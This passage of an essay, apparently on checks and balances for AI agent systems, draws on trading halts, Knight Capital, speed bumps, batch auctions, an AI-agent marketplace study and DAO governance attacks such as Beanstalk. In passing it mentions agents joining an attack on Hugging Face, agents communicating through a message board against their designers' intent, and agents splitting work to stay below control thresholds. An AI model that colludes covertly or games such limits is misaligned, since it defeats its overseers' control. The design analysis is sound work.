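At about 2:45 the trouble spread to individual stocks, where pauses did harm. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved beyond certain limits, so that people could assess the situation. Those people had to work out whether the price data were wrong, whether their firm could bear more risk, and whether exchanges would later cancel some trades. Some feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market. Others went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could follow only some of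 the stocks.

Unlike the E-mini pause, these pauses gave people time to think. But the exchanges stayed open, and sell orders kept arriving after the usual buyers had left. Some orders were filled at stub quotes, which are placeholder prices far from the market that firms post only because they have to quote something. A few shares traded at a penny, and others at $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, once people had checked their data and systems.

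Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges cancelled all of these trades after the market closed. This worked because they had a complete record of the trades and control over them, but it did not help anyone who had sold at a 55% loss.

The E-mini pause stopped buyers and sellers together, which was possible because all E-mini trading takes place on one exchange. A firm that paused its own system stopped only its own trading. An agent that stops to think has the same problem if other agents carry on, as happened when one agent refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. A pause meant to give people time has to apply to everyone whose actions they are trying to judge.

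### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, had no automatic stop where it needed one. In July 2012 it installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a later change had disabled the part that recognised when an order was complete. When trading opened on 1 August, customer orders activated the old code, which kept sending orders to the market after Knight had filled the customers' orders.

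According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), 212 customer orders produced over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails naming the faulty function, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw large holdings build up in one account. Their monitoring tool relied entirely on people. It raised no alarm, didn't show the limits that applied, and lagged when volume was high, so staff responded slowly and with outdated information.

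They searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. This activated the old code on those servers too and made the problem worse. The race model doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that a checker who finds a harm in time also stops it.

A five-second pause would have done Knight almost no good, saving it less than $1 million if its losses had accumulated evenly, and then the same faulty code would have resumed. On 6 May 2010 the selling program also resumed as before, but the buyers around it had changed. Knight's fault was in the program itself, so it had to stay off until somebody repaired it. The SEC said that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

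An automatic limit could have disconnected Knight's system almost immediately. The account where the positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block orders. By the end, Knight held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold short. If the positions had grown at a steady rate, the account would have passed its limit in under a second.

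A trigger based on a fall in the whole market would have been much less useful, since Knight was buying some stocks and selling others. The SEC (2013), which fined Knight $12 million in a settlement, said the firm lacked a simpler control, a comparison of the orders leaving its system with the orders that had entered it. This comparison requires no judgement about whether a trade is wise.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

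After the flash crash, regulators added protections for individual stocks, beginning with trial pauses in June 2010. On 31 May 2012, the SEC approved a replacement called Limit Up-Limit Down and revised the market-wide halts, according to its *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*.

Limit Up-Limit Down sets a moving band around each stock's average price over the past five minutes. For most large companies' shares, the band is 5% either way for most of the day, so a stock that has averaged $100 can trade only between $95 and $105. If the cheapest offer to sell drops to $95 and ordinary trading doesn't resume within 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and then reopens it with an auction.

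Programs therefore get 15 seconds to restore an ordinary market before people get five minutes. That is long enough for someone to check a data feed or see whether the company has announced anything, though not to work out what the company is worth. The market-wide halts allow more time:

| Trigger | What stops | How long |
|---|---|---|
| A stock stuck at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | That stock | At least 5 minutes |
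| S&P 500 down 7% from the previous close | All US stock trading | 15 minutes |
| S&P 500 down 13% | All US stock trading | 15 minutes |
| S&P 500 down 20% | All US stock trading | The rest of the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day and don't apply after 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the market closes. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day.

### How the halts worked in 2015 and 2020

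The first severe test of the single-stock rules came on 24 August 2015. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that before the stock exchanges opened at 9:30, the most heavily traded S&P 500 fund was already more than 5% below its previous close, and E-mini futures had fallen 5%, the most the rules then allowed.

Trading was halted 1,278 times on the morning of August 24. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* explains how one safeguard set off another. Exchange-traded funds are baskets of shares that investors can buy and sell like a single stock. Safeguards against severe sell-offs delayed the start of trading on the New York Stock Exchange for nearly half of the shares in these funds. Without those share prices, traders couldn't tell what the funds were worth. The funds' prices then plunged, which triggered more halts.

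Late openings in New York can't fully explain the volatility, since a fund holding only shares listed on Nasdaq, a different exchange, was also extremely volatile. But The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* likewise reports that the SEC found opening procedures and trading rules had made matters worse. A halt that stops a false price from spreading can also hide a true price that someone else needs. Agent branches that depend on one another's output could have the same problem if each could be frozen separately.

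The market-wide rules worked more smoothly in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread. The S&P 500 fell 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. The decline never reached 13%. On the first three days the index closed below its level at the start of the halt, down 7.6%, 9.5% and 12%. On 18 March it partly recovered and closed down 5.2%.

Prices were falling because of a real threat to the economy, so there was little reason to expect a halt to push them back up. The 15 minutes gave people time to check orders, find cash and read the news before they traded again. Trading resumed in an orderly way, but this is only modest evidence that the halts helped, because nobody can know how those days would have gone without them.

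### China's four-day experiment and the magnet effect

China introduced market-wide halts on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. The index reached both thresholds on the first day, the second about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached the 5% threshold within 15 minutes of opening and the 7% threshold within about two minutes of reopening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

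Many people blamed the magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt rush to trade before it begins and so bring it closer. Suppose an investor plans to sell some shares in the afternoon, but the index is down 6% at eleven in the morning. If it falls one more percentage point, the market will close for the day and the investor will have to keep the shares overnight. It is sensible to sell immediately, but if enough investors do so, they push the index down to the level that closes the market.

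In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing use a mathematical model to show that this doesn't require panic. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares can't reduce their risk while the market is closed, so they sell some beforehand. The price moves towards what more pessimistic investors will pay. A halt triggered by falling prices therefore tends to lower prices, make them more volatile and raise the chance that they reach the threshold. The model leaves out faulty programs like Knight's, which are one of the main reasons for having a halt.

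China's rules made a rush to sell especially likely, because the threshold for closing the market for the day was only two percentage points beyond the threshold for a short halt. In the United States the gap was 13 points. Chinese shares were also falling for other reasons, including weak economic news and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The four US halts of 2020 provide little evidence about the magnet effect, because three of them came within six minutes of the opening, when traders had hardly any time to rush.

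Agents might behave the same way if they know where a threshold lies. An agent that is nearing a freeze with its job unfinished has a reason to hurry, or to split its work into pieces that stay below the limit. A per-minute spending cap gives it less reason to hurry than a cap on total spending that shuts it down for the day, because its allowance renews every minute.

### Which thresholds agents could use

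The most useful idea an agent constitution could take from the exchanges is a threshold that people agree on beforehand and a program enforces. Knight's staff had no rule requiring them to stop, and neither did OpenAI's on-call staff when they found the message board. OpenAI wanted its agents to work separately, so the right limit on messages between them was zero. An automatic stop at the first message would not have required anyone to work out what the agents were planning.

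The comparison Knight lacked would also suit agent branches. If a rule-making agent authorises 212 payments, a program can block the 213th without assessing any of them. Similar limits could apply to deletions, new passwords or the amount of money sent in an hour. These limits work only if every action passes through a point where the program can block it, as every E-mini order does.

But much of what separation of powers is meant to prevent can't be measured the way a price can. An exchange can watch a price because thousands of traders produce it continuously and everyone sees the same number. An agent that awards a contract to its owner's company may produce only a single, correctly authorised payment of ordinary size. A judging agent that always interprets a rule in favour of one branch may issue no more rulings than an honest one. Somebody has to examine the reasons for such decisions,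 which a count of the agent's actions doesn't show.

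## Speed bumps and batch auctions

A trading halt begins only after prices have moved too far. Some exchanges also slow trading on ordinary days, using either speed bumps or batch auctions. A speed bump is a short fixed delay that an exchange adds to messages before it processes them. A batch auction collects orders over an interval and settles them together, so that nobody gains by arriving earlier within it. Both reduce the profit from being a few millionths of a second ahead of everyone else, but both have drawbacks.

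### Why being first pays

Most exchanges trade continuously, which means they handle orders one at a time as they arrive. If two traders want the same offer, the earlier one gets it. The economist Eric Budish, who favours batch auctions, points out in a set of slides that under this "serial processing" someone is always first, even if only by a nanosecond (Budish 2016).

Being first is valuable because posted prices go out of date. SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, follows the same index as the E-mini futures that crashed in 2010, so their prices move together over a few minutes, but not over a millisecond. When the E-mini price rises, anyone still offering SPY at the old price is briefly selling too cheaply. Fast traders rush to buy, and the dealer who posted the offer rushes to withdraw it. They have all seen the same public price, so one of them can win with just a faster connection.

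*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studied these opportunities using millisecond-level data direct from exchanges. As traders became faster, the median opportunity shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011 but remained just as profitable, according to a summary by the Richmond Fed, part of the US central bank. A firm that stops investing in speed loses to its rivals, but if every firm invests, none gets ahead. Dealers recover their losses by widening the gap between the prices at which they buy and sell, so investors pay for the competition.

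Ordinary order-book data show only the winners of a race to trade or cancel first. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) used the London Stock Exchange's message records, which also include failed attempts. It found about one race a minute for each stock in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. Races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) and made up about 20% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses.

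The average race was worth only about half the smallest allowed price change, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races cost about 0.5 basis points across all trading, or $5 on a $100,000 trade. They think eliminating the races would cut the cost of liquidity, roughly the cost of being able to trade at once, by 17%. Their figure for share markets worldwide, about $5 billion a year, is less certain because it extends the London results to other exchanges.

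### Two traders, ten microseconds apart

Suppose a dealer is offering a share at $100.00 when news makes it worth $100.10. A fast trader's order to buy reaches the exchange 50 microseconds after the news, and the dealer's message withdrawing the offer arrives at 60 microseconds.

| Rule | Buy order processed | Withdrawal processed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous trading | 50 microseconds | 60 microseconds | The trader gains 10 cents |
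| Equal delay of 350 microseconds | 400 microseconds | 410 microseconds | The trader gains 10 cents |
| Same delay, on buy orders only | 400 microseconds | 60 microseconds | The dealer escapes |
| Batch every 100 milliseconds, both messages in one batch | End of the batch | End of the batch | The dealer escapes |
| Batch boundary falls between the messages | End of the first batch | End of the next batch | The trader can still gain up to 10 cents |

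An equal delay doesn't change the result here because it moves both messages back by the same amount. An unequal delay reverses the result, but only because the exchange has chosen to protect the dealer. If the delay applied to withdrawals instead, it would protect the trader.

The batch in the example lasts a tenth of a second, an interval Budish and colleagues suggest. The exchange takes the dealer's withdrawal into account before it sets one price for the whole batch. If the news comes at a random moment, the chance that a batch ends within the 10-microsecond gap is one in 10,000. For a dealer who is 10 milliseconds behind, the chance is one in ten, so batches offset small differences in speed better than large ones.

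Even a dealer who misses the batch gets some protection if several fast traders want the share. In a batch auction they can't win by arriving first, so they have to compete on price, and their bids push it towards $100.10.

### How IEX benefits from an equal delay

IEX, a US stock exchange, sends all incoming orders and cancellations through a coil of optical fibre, originally 38 miles long, which delays them by 350 microseconds. Because everyone faces the same delay, it shouldn't affect who wins a race between two traders. The delay still works because IEX doesn't delay the price data it receives from other exchanges, so it can change some prices itself before a trader's order gets through.

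These are the prices of pegged orders, which a customer ties to the best price in the market instead of a fixed amount. In an example from IEX, a hidden order to buy is pegged to the best bid, $10.00. The best bid elsewhere then falls to $9.99, and a fast trader tries to sell to the pegged order at the old price. While the trader's order travels through the coil, IEX lowers the pegged order to $9.99 without any action by the customer.

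The speed bump protects only orders whose prices IEX itself updates. In a 2020 order, the SEC noted that the speed bump alone did nothing for publicly displayed orders or for hidden orders at a fixed price. IEX's chief operating officer compares an exchange to a referee, who should be faster than the fastest player. The comparison also fits an automatic check on AI agents, because a program that can stop payments has more time to act if every payment has to wait and its own stop commands don't.

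### Who pays for the delay

In September 2015, the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced an unequal delay. Orders that could trade immediately against a standing offer were held for a random one to three milliseconds, Markets Media reported at the launch. This gave dealers time to see trading on other exchanges and withdraw their offers on Alpha before the delayed orders arrived.

The evidence on Alpha's delay is mixed. Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, found that fast dealers on Alpha earned more at the expense of other dealers and overall market quality. An earlier version of the paper reported higher costs across the market for traders who accept standing offers. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) contrasts the 2017 result with work by Anderson and colleagues, who found no direct effect on the gap between buying and selling prices. Alpha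 also introduced a minimum size for posted orders, which makes the effect of the delay harder to isolate. According to TSX, the exchange has since replaced the random delay with a fixed delay of one millisecond.

A delay can also shift a cost instead of removing it. *Order Protection through Delayed Messaging* (Aldrich and Friedman, 2018) uses a mathematical model of exchanges such as IEX and finds that the delay can make trades cheaper but typically raises the cost of queueing for them.

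Batch auctions delay price changes as well as trades. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, stresses that no trade can happen between auctions, so news that arrives just after one can't affect the price until the next. An order that arrives at a random moment waits half the interval on average, or 50 milliseconds if auctions run every tenth of a second. Shortening the interval keeps prices more current but brings back part of the race to trade first.

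The best frequency for batch auctions depends on how news arrives. Aldridge cites a model by Du and Zhu in which auctions should match the timetable of scheduled news. If news arrives unpredictably, auctions should be far more frequent than the news, since traders would otherwise be stuck with positions they no longer want.

European exchanges already run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. These auctions provide little evidence about whether batch auctions could replace continuous trading and set prices by themselves, because most of them relied on continuous markets for their prices. Aldridge reports that a review by the European Securities and Markets Authority found that 99.9% of orders in these auctions took their price from a reference set elsewhere.

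### Taiwan gives up its batches

The Taiwan Stock Exchange offers a better test because it ran batch auctions throughout the trading day. Between 2010 and 2014 it shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 5. A study by Twu and Wang, which Aldridge cites, found that this improved the market overall, although measures of price efficiency gave mixed results. On 23 March 2020 the exchange switched to continuous trading except at the open and close, expecting the change to make trading more efficient and information more transparent.

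Aldridge also summarises research by Lee and colleagues on the 2020 switch. Shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices reflected information better, but the second effect was marginal for large companies. This suggests that batches had slowed the market most where information was already scarce. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) describes the switch more favourably, reporting that the volume of waiting orders more than doubled, trading rose by 15% and volatility fell by 18%.

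Citadel Securities is a high-speed trading firm with a financial interest in continuous markets. The switch also came during the pandemic sell-off, so a before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of the new rule with the market's recovery. Other academic work on the same change found higher trading costs and fewer displayed orders, so even the direction of the effect is disputed. It is clearer who gained. Lee and colleagues found that faster traders captured more of the benefits and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more, as would be expected if the switch had restored the advantage of being first.

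### AI buyers and the first offer

An exchange rewards speed because of its rules for processing orders. A market of AI agents can reward speed without such rules if buyers accept the first offer they receive.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market built at Microsoft, with language models acting for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives proposals and pays for the one it chooses. The customers wanted Mexican food or a building contractor, plus features such as outdoor seating, and each agent had to meet all its customer's requirements at the lowest price. The researchers ran each experiment five times, with models including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several smaller ones.

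Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a blog post on the project, gives these shares of purchases by the order in which proposals arrived:

| Buyer's model | First proposal | Second proposal | Third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

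Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that answers first, but the weakest effect they report is 4.5-fold. When GPT-4.1 looked for contractors, it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

These percentages all match whole numbers out of 15, so each may be based on only 15 purchases. A separate test used three identical businesses to check whether buyers prefer the one at the top of the search results. If the arrival test also used identical businesses, the buyers lost nothing by taking the first proposal, and a customer in a hurry might want them to. In that case, the experiment shows that the agents stopped looking early, but not that they would have turned down a better offer that came later.

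Indirect evidence suggests that stopping early does harm. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses, received poor proposals early and accepted them. They also consider that the longer lists may have confused the agents.

Later work has examined related habits but has not repeated the arrival test. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between hotels in 3,600 tasks, each shown with the options in both orders. Five small models picked the first hotel listed 88 to 100% of the time, but the choices of the other 23 depended substantially on features such as price and quality. The models saw all the options at once, so they could not choose one before the others arrived. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found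 a strong bias towards earlier options among AI shoppers, so list order may still matter for some models.

Training may also help. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), three buyers opened with nearly identical bids. An untrained selling agent immediately pursued the slightly higher bid and captured 1.5% of the available gain. A trained agent tested all three buyers before choosing and captured 84.7%. The untrained agent chose the highest opening bid rather than the earliest, but it made a similar mistake by committing before it knew enough.

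The marketplace could also change its rules to hold proposals for a few seconds and then deliver them together in random order, so that answering first would bring no advantage. Judging by *PriceBench*, most of the stronger models would probably compare the proposals. *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* (2026) makes the general case for this approach, arguing that evaluators should ask which behaviour the rules make profitable as well as how the agents behave.

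### Rounds for agent branches

Speed matters among agent branches whenever the first act decides the outcome. Suppose a rule-making agent bans payments to a supplier, but a spending agent's payment to that supplier arrives 10 milliseconds before the ban. If the system handles messages in order of arrival, the payment goes through. If it collects messages in one-second rounds, both will usually fall in the same round, where arriving first gives the spending agent no advantage.

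If a ban and a payment arrive in the same round, the constitution needs a rule for which prevails. A batch auction can use prices to settle orders that count as simultaneous, but a ban and a payment have no common price. Letting the ban prevail would preserve the check. Drawing lots would treat the two branches equally but let half of the forbidden payments through.

A one-second round puts slow and fast programs on the same footing, but it doesn't help a person. The human checker in the worked model needed about three hours. Rounds alone also would not remove an advantage that comes from having a better model. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market for bets on the release of datasets, in which Claude models read the news and traded for clients. When the market's sponsor paid for new evidence, clients of Claude Sonnet earned more than clients of the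 weaker Claude Haiku in all six runs. When the sponsor paid for every report, even a repeated one, the average gap was less than a quarter as large.

A checker also has to see what it is checking. Frequent batch auctions keep bids sealed until the exchange settles them, which is sensible among competitors but would prevent a checker from reading an act before it took effect. If submissions were visible during the round, an agent could still submit a harmful act just before the end and leave almost no time to examine it. A round meant to support a veto therefore needs two parts, one in which branches submit their acts and another in which the system publishes them and waits for objections. Submissions can close after one second, but the objection period has to be long enough for the slowest checker whose objection should count, and no act from the round can take effect before it ends.

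## Waiting periods in blockchain governance

In some blockchain organisations, members already vote on decisions through software that publishes the result and waits a set time before carrying it out. These organisations control large sums and attract thieves, so their history shows how well waiting periods work when people try hard to get around them.

### From a vote to an automatic payment

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that manages money or software through smart contracts, the self-running blockchain programs that AgentCity would also use. Most DAOs rely on token voting. The DAO issues tokens that anyone can buy, and each token normally counts as one vote, like a share in a company. A member proposes a decision as code, for example code that pays $1 million to a contractor. If the proposal gets enough votes, the smart contract runs the code, and no official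 has to sign the payment.

A timelock is code that holds an approved decision until a set time has passed. Compound, a DAO that runs a lending service, had a typical timetable in 2022, which Boardroom describes as two days to review a proposal, three days to vote and two days in the timelock. If nobody acts during those last two days, the decision takes effect.

The main purpose of the timelock is to give users who dislike a change time to withdraw their money before it takes effect, since a DAO can change almost any rule of the service it runs. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines 48 large DAOs. Of the 24 that vote on the blockchain itself, nine have no delay after the vote, and the rest wait between one and three days. The other 24 vote elsewhere and usually depend on trusted people to carry out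 the result, which gives those people an unofficial veto.

A flash loan lets someone borrow a huge sum without collateral, as long as they repay it within the same transaction. A blockchain transaction can contain many steps, which either all succeed or all fail. If the borrower can't repay at the last step, the blockchain reverses the earlier ones, so the lender can't lose the money. Someone with modest savings can therefore control a billion dollars during the transaction, and nobody else can act between its steps.

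### Beanstalk's misplaced day

Beanstalk issued a digital coin that was meant to be worth one dollar. People who deposited certain assets received votes on its rules. An ordinary proposal could take effect only after voting had closed. An emergency route, intended for repairs, allowed a proposal to take effect before voting closed if 24 hours had passed since its submission and two thirds of the votes supported it.

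On 16 April 2022, an attacker deposited enough to earn the right to make proposals and submitted one that would hand over the assets in Beanstalk's contract. A companion proposal offered $250,000 to Ukraine. The attacker then waited a day, as the rules required.

The rest took a single transaction, at about 12:24 UTC on 17 April, according to *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by the development team, Beanstalk Farms. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* traces the steps. The attacker borrowed $1 billion in three dollar-linked coins, plus smaller amounts of two others, and exchanged them for assets that carried votes. Depositing these assets gave the attacker more than 78% of the vote. The attacker then called the emergency function, which confirmed that a day had passed and that support exceeded two thirds, then ran the proposal. The proposal sent Beanstalk's assets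 to the attacker, who repaid the loans, including a $900,000 fee on the $1 billion, and kept what was left.

The Verge's *Beanstalk founders dismissed concerns about governance attacks before losing $182 million* reports that the attacker took out and repaid the loan in under 13 seconds. A faster monitor would not have helped, because the blockchain processes the whole sequence as a single transaction. Only a rule in Beanstalk's contract could have stopped the attack.

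Beanstalk lost about $182 million, while the attacker made about $76 million. Part of the loss was in Beanstalk's own coin, whose price fell by about 90%. The developers later destroyed the coins left in the attacker's contract.

The proposal met the 24-hour waiting requirement, but the wait protected no one because it came before the vote. gmhacker.eth points out in *Hack Analysis* that the ordinary route was safe from this attack, because voting closed before a proposal could take effect and a flash loan can't last beyond a single transaction. The emergency route let an attacker cast borrowed votes at the end of the wait and put the proposal into effect immediately.

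People had a day to read the proposal, and some noticed it. "We thought it was very strange," the developers said afterwards, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*, but they didn't realise that an attack was under way. They might not have learned much by reading it more carefully. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the proposal pointed to an address where the attacker placed no code until the final transaction. In the race model's terms, q was close to zero for anyone trying to judge what the code would do, however long they had. But a simple automatic rule could have rejected any proposal whose code was missing.

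The founders also had more than a day to consider the risk of flash loans. On 12 February, a user warned in Beanstalk's chat that the rules didn't account for governance attacks using flash loans. A developer replied that such manipulation was not a concern until the voting token became tradable. On 12 April, five days before the theft, someone asked about flash loans again, and the answer covered only price manipulation.

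### Votes that depend on the past

Wango and colleagues trace the attack to the false assumption by Beanstalk's designers that people would acquire votes, consider a proposal and carry it out one after another. The code did not require these steps to take any time, so the attacker could complete them all at once.

They find a related mistake at UPCX, which suffered a $70 million exploit on 1 April 2025. UPCX had waiting periods for users' withdrawals and for governance proposals, but none for administrators' actions. An attacker took over an administrator's wallet, installed a new version of the contract without the withdrawal delay, and moved 18.4 million tokens in one transaction.

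Their remedy for borrowed votes is a time-weighted snapshot. The software records how many tokens each address holds in every block, which is the batch of transactions a blockchain adds at one time. An address's voting power is then a weighted sum of its past holdings:

voting power = w₀t₀ + w₁t₁ + … + wₘtₘ

Here t is the number of tokens in each snapshot and w is the weight of that snapshot. Wango and colleagues give an example with weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, from oldest to newest. Someone who held 100 tokens throughout gets 120 votes, while someone who bought 1,000 tokens just before the last snapshot gets 100. Someone who borrows tokens through a flash loan gets none, because the block containing the loan isn't complete when the vote takes place.

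The paper doesn't test the rule with a simulation or a working system. It argues from past cases that the rule would have stopped the Beanstalk attack, which seems right, and leaves the choice of weights to later research. Whoever sets the weights decides how much protection the rule gives. The paper also suggests shifting the weight towards recent holdings when a DAO wants to encourage trading, which would make newly bought votes powerful again.

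Recording every balance in every block is also expensive. Ethereum, which hosts most of these DAOs, adds about 7,000 blocks a day, so a month of history would require about 210,000 snapshots. Holding tokens for a long time is also only a rough sign of good intentions, since a newcomer may care more about the project than someone who bought tokens years ago and no longer follows it.

### Compound's last 34 minutes

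A patient attacker doesn't need a flash loan. In 2024 a large investor known as Humpy and a group called the Golden Boys asked Compound to put some of its treasury into an investment vault linked to them. Voters rejected two proposals to invest 92,000 COMP, Compound's voting token. The third, Proposal 289, was for 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million.

Voting ran from 25 to 28 July. Pahari and colleagues found that 563,591 of the 682,191 votes in favour, or nearly 83%, arrived in the last 34 minutes. Until then, supporters had cast about 118,600 votes, far fewer than the 400,000 the proposal needed to be valid. Haig reported in *Compound Community Accuses Notorious Whale Of Engineering Governance Attack* that it passed with 51.84% of the vote.

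Opponents had three days to vote, but only about half an hour in which they could see that they were losing. Voting on a blockchain requires a fee, and the group's two earlier defeats had given opponents little reason to think the third vote would be close. In May, a researcher at the security firm OpenZeppelin had warned that a new delegate suddenly controlled 325,333 COMP. But the group held more than 680,000, so even people who took the warning seriously would have underestimated its voting power.

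Time-weighted snapshots might have done little here, because the group bought most of its tokens over about four months and borrowed the rest. Unless the snapshots went back several months, most of these votes would have counted in full.

Several DAOs now make last-minute votes less useful. Angle, Origin and Frax extend the vote by two days if a proposal reaches its minimum number of votes late. OpenZeppelin offers standard code that does something similar. Such a rule would have applied to Proposal 289 and given opponents time to respond. On the final day of voting, Lido accepts only votes against a proposal.

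Compound had no vetoer, but its decision still had to wait before taking effect, and the two sides used that time to bargain. Haig's *Compound Agrees To Distribute 30% Of Reserves To COMP Stakers* reports that Compound's head of business development offered a scheme that would give 30% of the protocol's current and future reserves to people who locked up their COMP, if Humpy cancelled Proposal 289 by the end of 29 July. Otherwise Compound would go ahead with Proposal 290, which would install a new voting contract and strip the delegate of power. Humpy cancelled the proposal. CoinDesk's *COMP Token Rises as Whale Backs Down on Supposed 'Governance Attack'* (2024) reported that the DAO would control the new scheme, which addressed a common objection to the vault.

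The delay prevented the transfer, but it also gave Humpy time to bargain over withdrawing the decision. Anyone who can pass a harmful decision and then offer to withdraw it can profit even if it never takes effect. Whether this was an attack is debatable, since the group won a vote under the published rules.

Compound later created a Proposal Guardian, a small committee that can cancel a proposal during its waiting period. The committee uses a multisig, a blockchain account that acts only when a set number of its keyholders agree. If the committee had existed in July, Compound could have cancelled Proposal 289 without offering anything in return. The committee could also cancel a harmless proposal that most voters wanted.

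### How often somebody used the wait

Compound was unusual in having so many people watching. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) found that holders voted with only about 5% of all tokens on average across the DAOs they measured. Of the 28 incidents they collected, 14 involved someone gaining or already holding a large share of the votes, and only nine involved faults in the code. The rest relied on bribery or on misleading people, and eight incidents combined more than one method.

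Synthetify, one of the DAOs in the survey, had a seven-day voting period. An attacker spent two months submitting more than 20 meaningless proposals to see whether anyone would object. Nobody else voted on any of them. The attacker then hid a theft in another proposal, which passed without opposition in October 2023. A longer period would probably have made no difference, because nobody was actively checking proposals.

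Tornado Cash voters considered and approved a proposal with a hidden function that let the attacker replace its code afterwards. The system then ran code the voters had not examined. Timelocks can protect a DAO against this only if the code can't change once the wait begins.

Indexed Finance survived two attempts to take its funds in November 2023, partly because of the order in which decisions would take effect. After the first attempt narrowly failed, members proposed making the remaining funds permanently inaccessible to everyone. A second attacker bought enough tokens to win a vote on taking the funds, but the members' proposal would take effect first because it was a day older. Neither side wanted to lose the funds, and the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000.

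Pahari and colleagues reviewed the same 28 incidents and judged that different voting rules would have prevented 16 of them. Ten of the 16 depended on acquiring tokens. Five of those ten attacks failed, and in all five someone could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. Yuan Finance also had a vetoer, but the vetoer didn't cancel the malicious proposal and the attack succeeded. The numbers are small, and published lists probably miss attempts that failed quietly. Still, these cases fit the distinction between having a veto and using it, which also matters for people who approve coding agents' commands.

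### Lido's delay grows with the number of objectors

A fixed delay of two days may be too short to organise opposition to a dangerous change, while a delay of two months would hold up hundreds of routine ones. A plan for Compound, listed on the DAO vote-tracking site Goverland, would make the delay depend on objections. A council could change certain settings after three days, but objections from holders of 200,000 COMP would add three more days, and objections from holders of 400,000 would cancel the change.

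Lido has built a larger version, which it calls dual governance. Lido pools its users' ether, the currency of Ethereum, and locks it up to help run the network in return for a reward. Users receive a token, stETH, that represents their deposit, but holders of a different token, LDO, vote on Lido's rules. Much like the owners in AgentCity, stETH holders bear the losses while others vote.

Since mid-2025, a decision by LDO holders has had to wait at least three days before taking effect. An stETH holder who objects can place tokens in a special contract, known as an escrow. Once the escrow contains 1% of all stETH, the wait grows for every pending decision. Between 1% and 10%, each extra percentage point adds about four and a half days:

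| Share of stETH in escrow | Extra delay |
|---|---|
| Less than 1% | None |
| 1% | 5 days |
| 5.5% | 25 days |
| 10% or more | 45 days |

If objectors still hold at least 10% when the 45 days are over, they gain the right to leave first, which Lido calls a "rage quit". Lido converts their stETH back into ether, and LDO holders can't carry out any decision until this is complete. The exit right makes the delay useful because Ethereum limits how quickly ether can leave the staking system. A large group might need weeks to withdraw, and a three-day timelock would end before most of its members could leave.

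The design also makes opposition costly to fake. Objectors have to lock up their own deposits for at least several hours, so a flash loan can't trigger the longer wait. During that wait, LDO holders can cancel the disputed decision, and objectors who change their minds can withdraw their tokens.

People still have to notice the decision within the first three days. If the pool were worth $20 billion, the first threshold would require $200 million in deposits. Many stETH holders use their tokens as security for loans and couldn't move them quickly. But one very rich objector could delay every decision by five days, including urgent ones. A committee can break certain deadlocks, for example if a fault stops withdrawals and objectors can't finish leaving.

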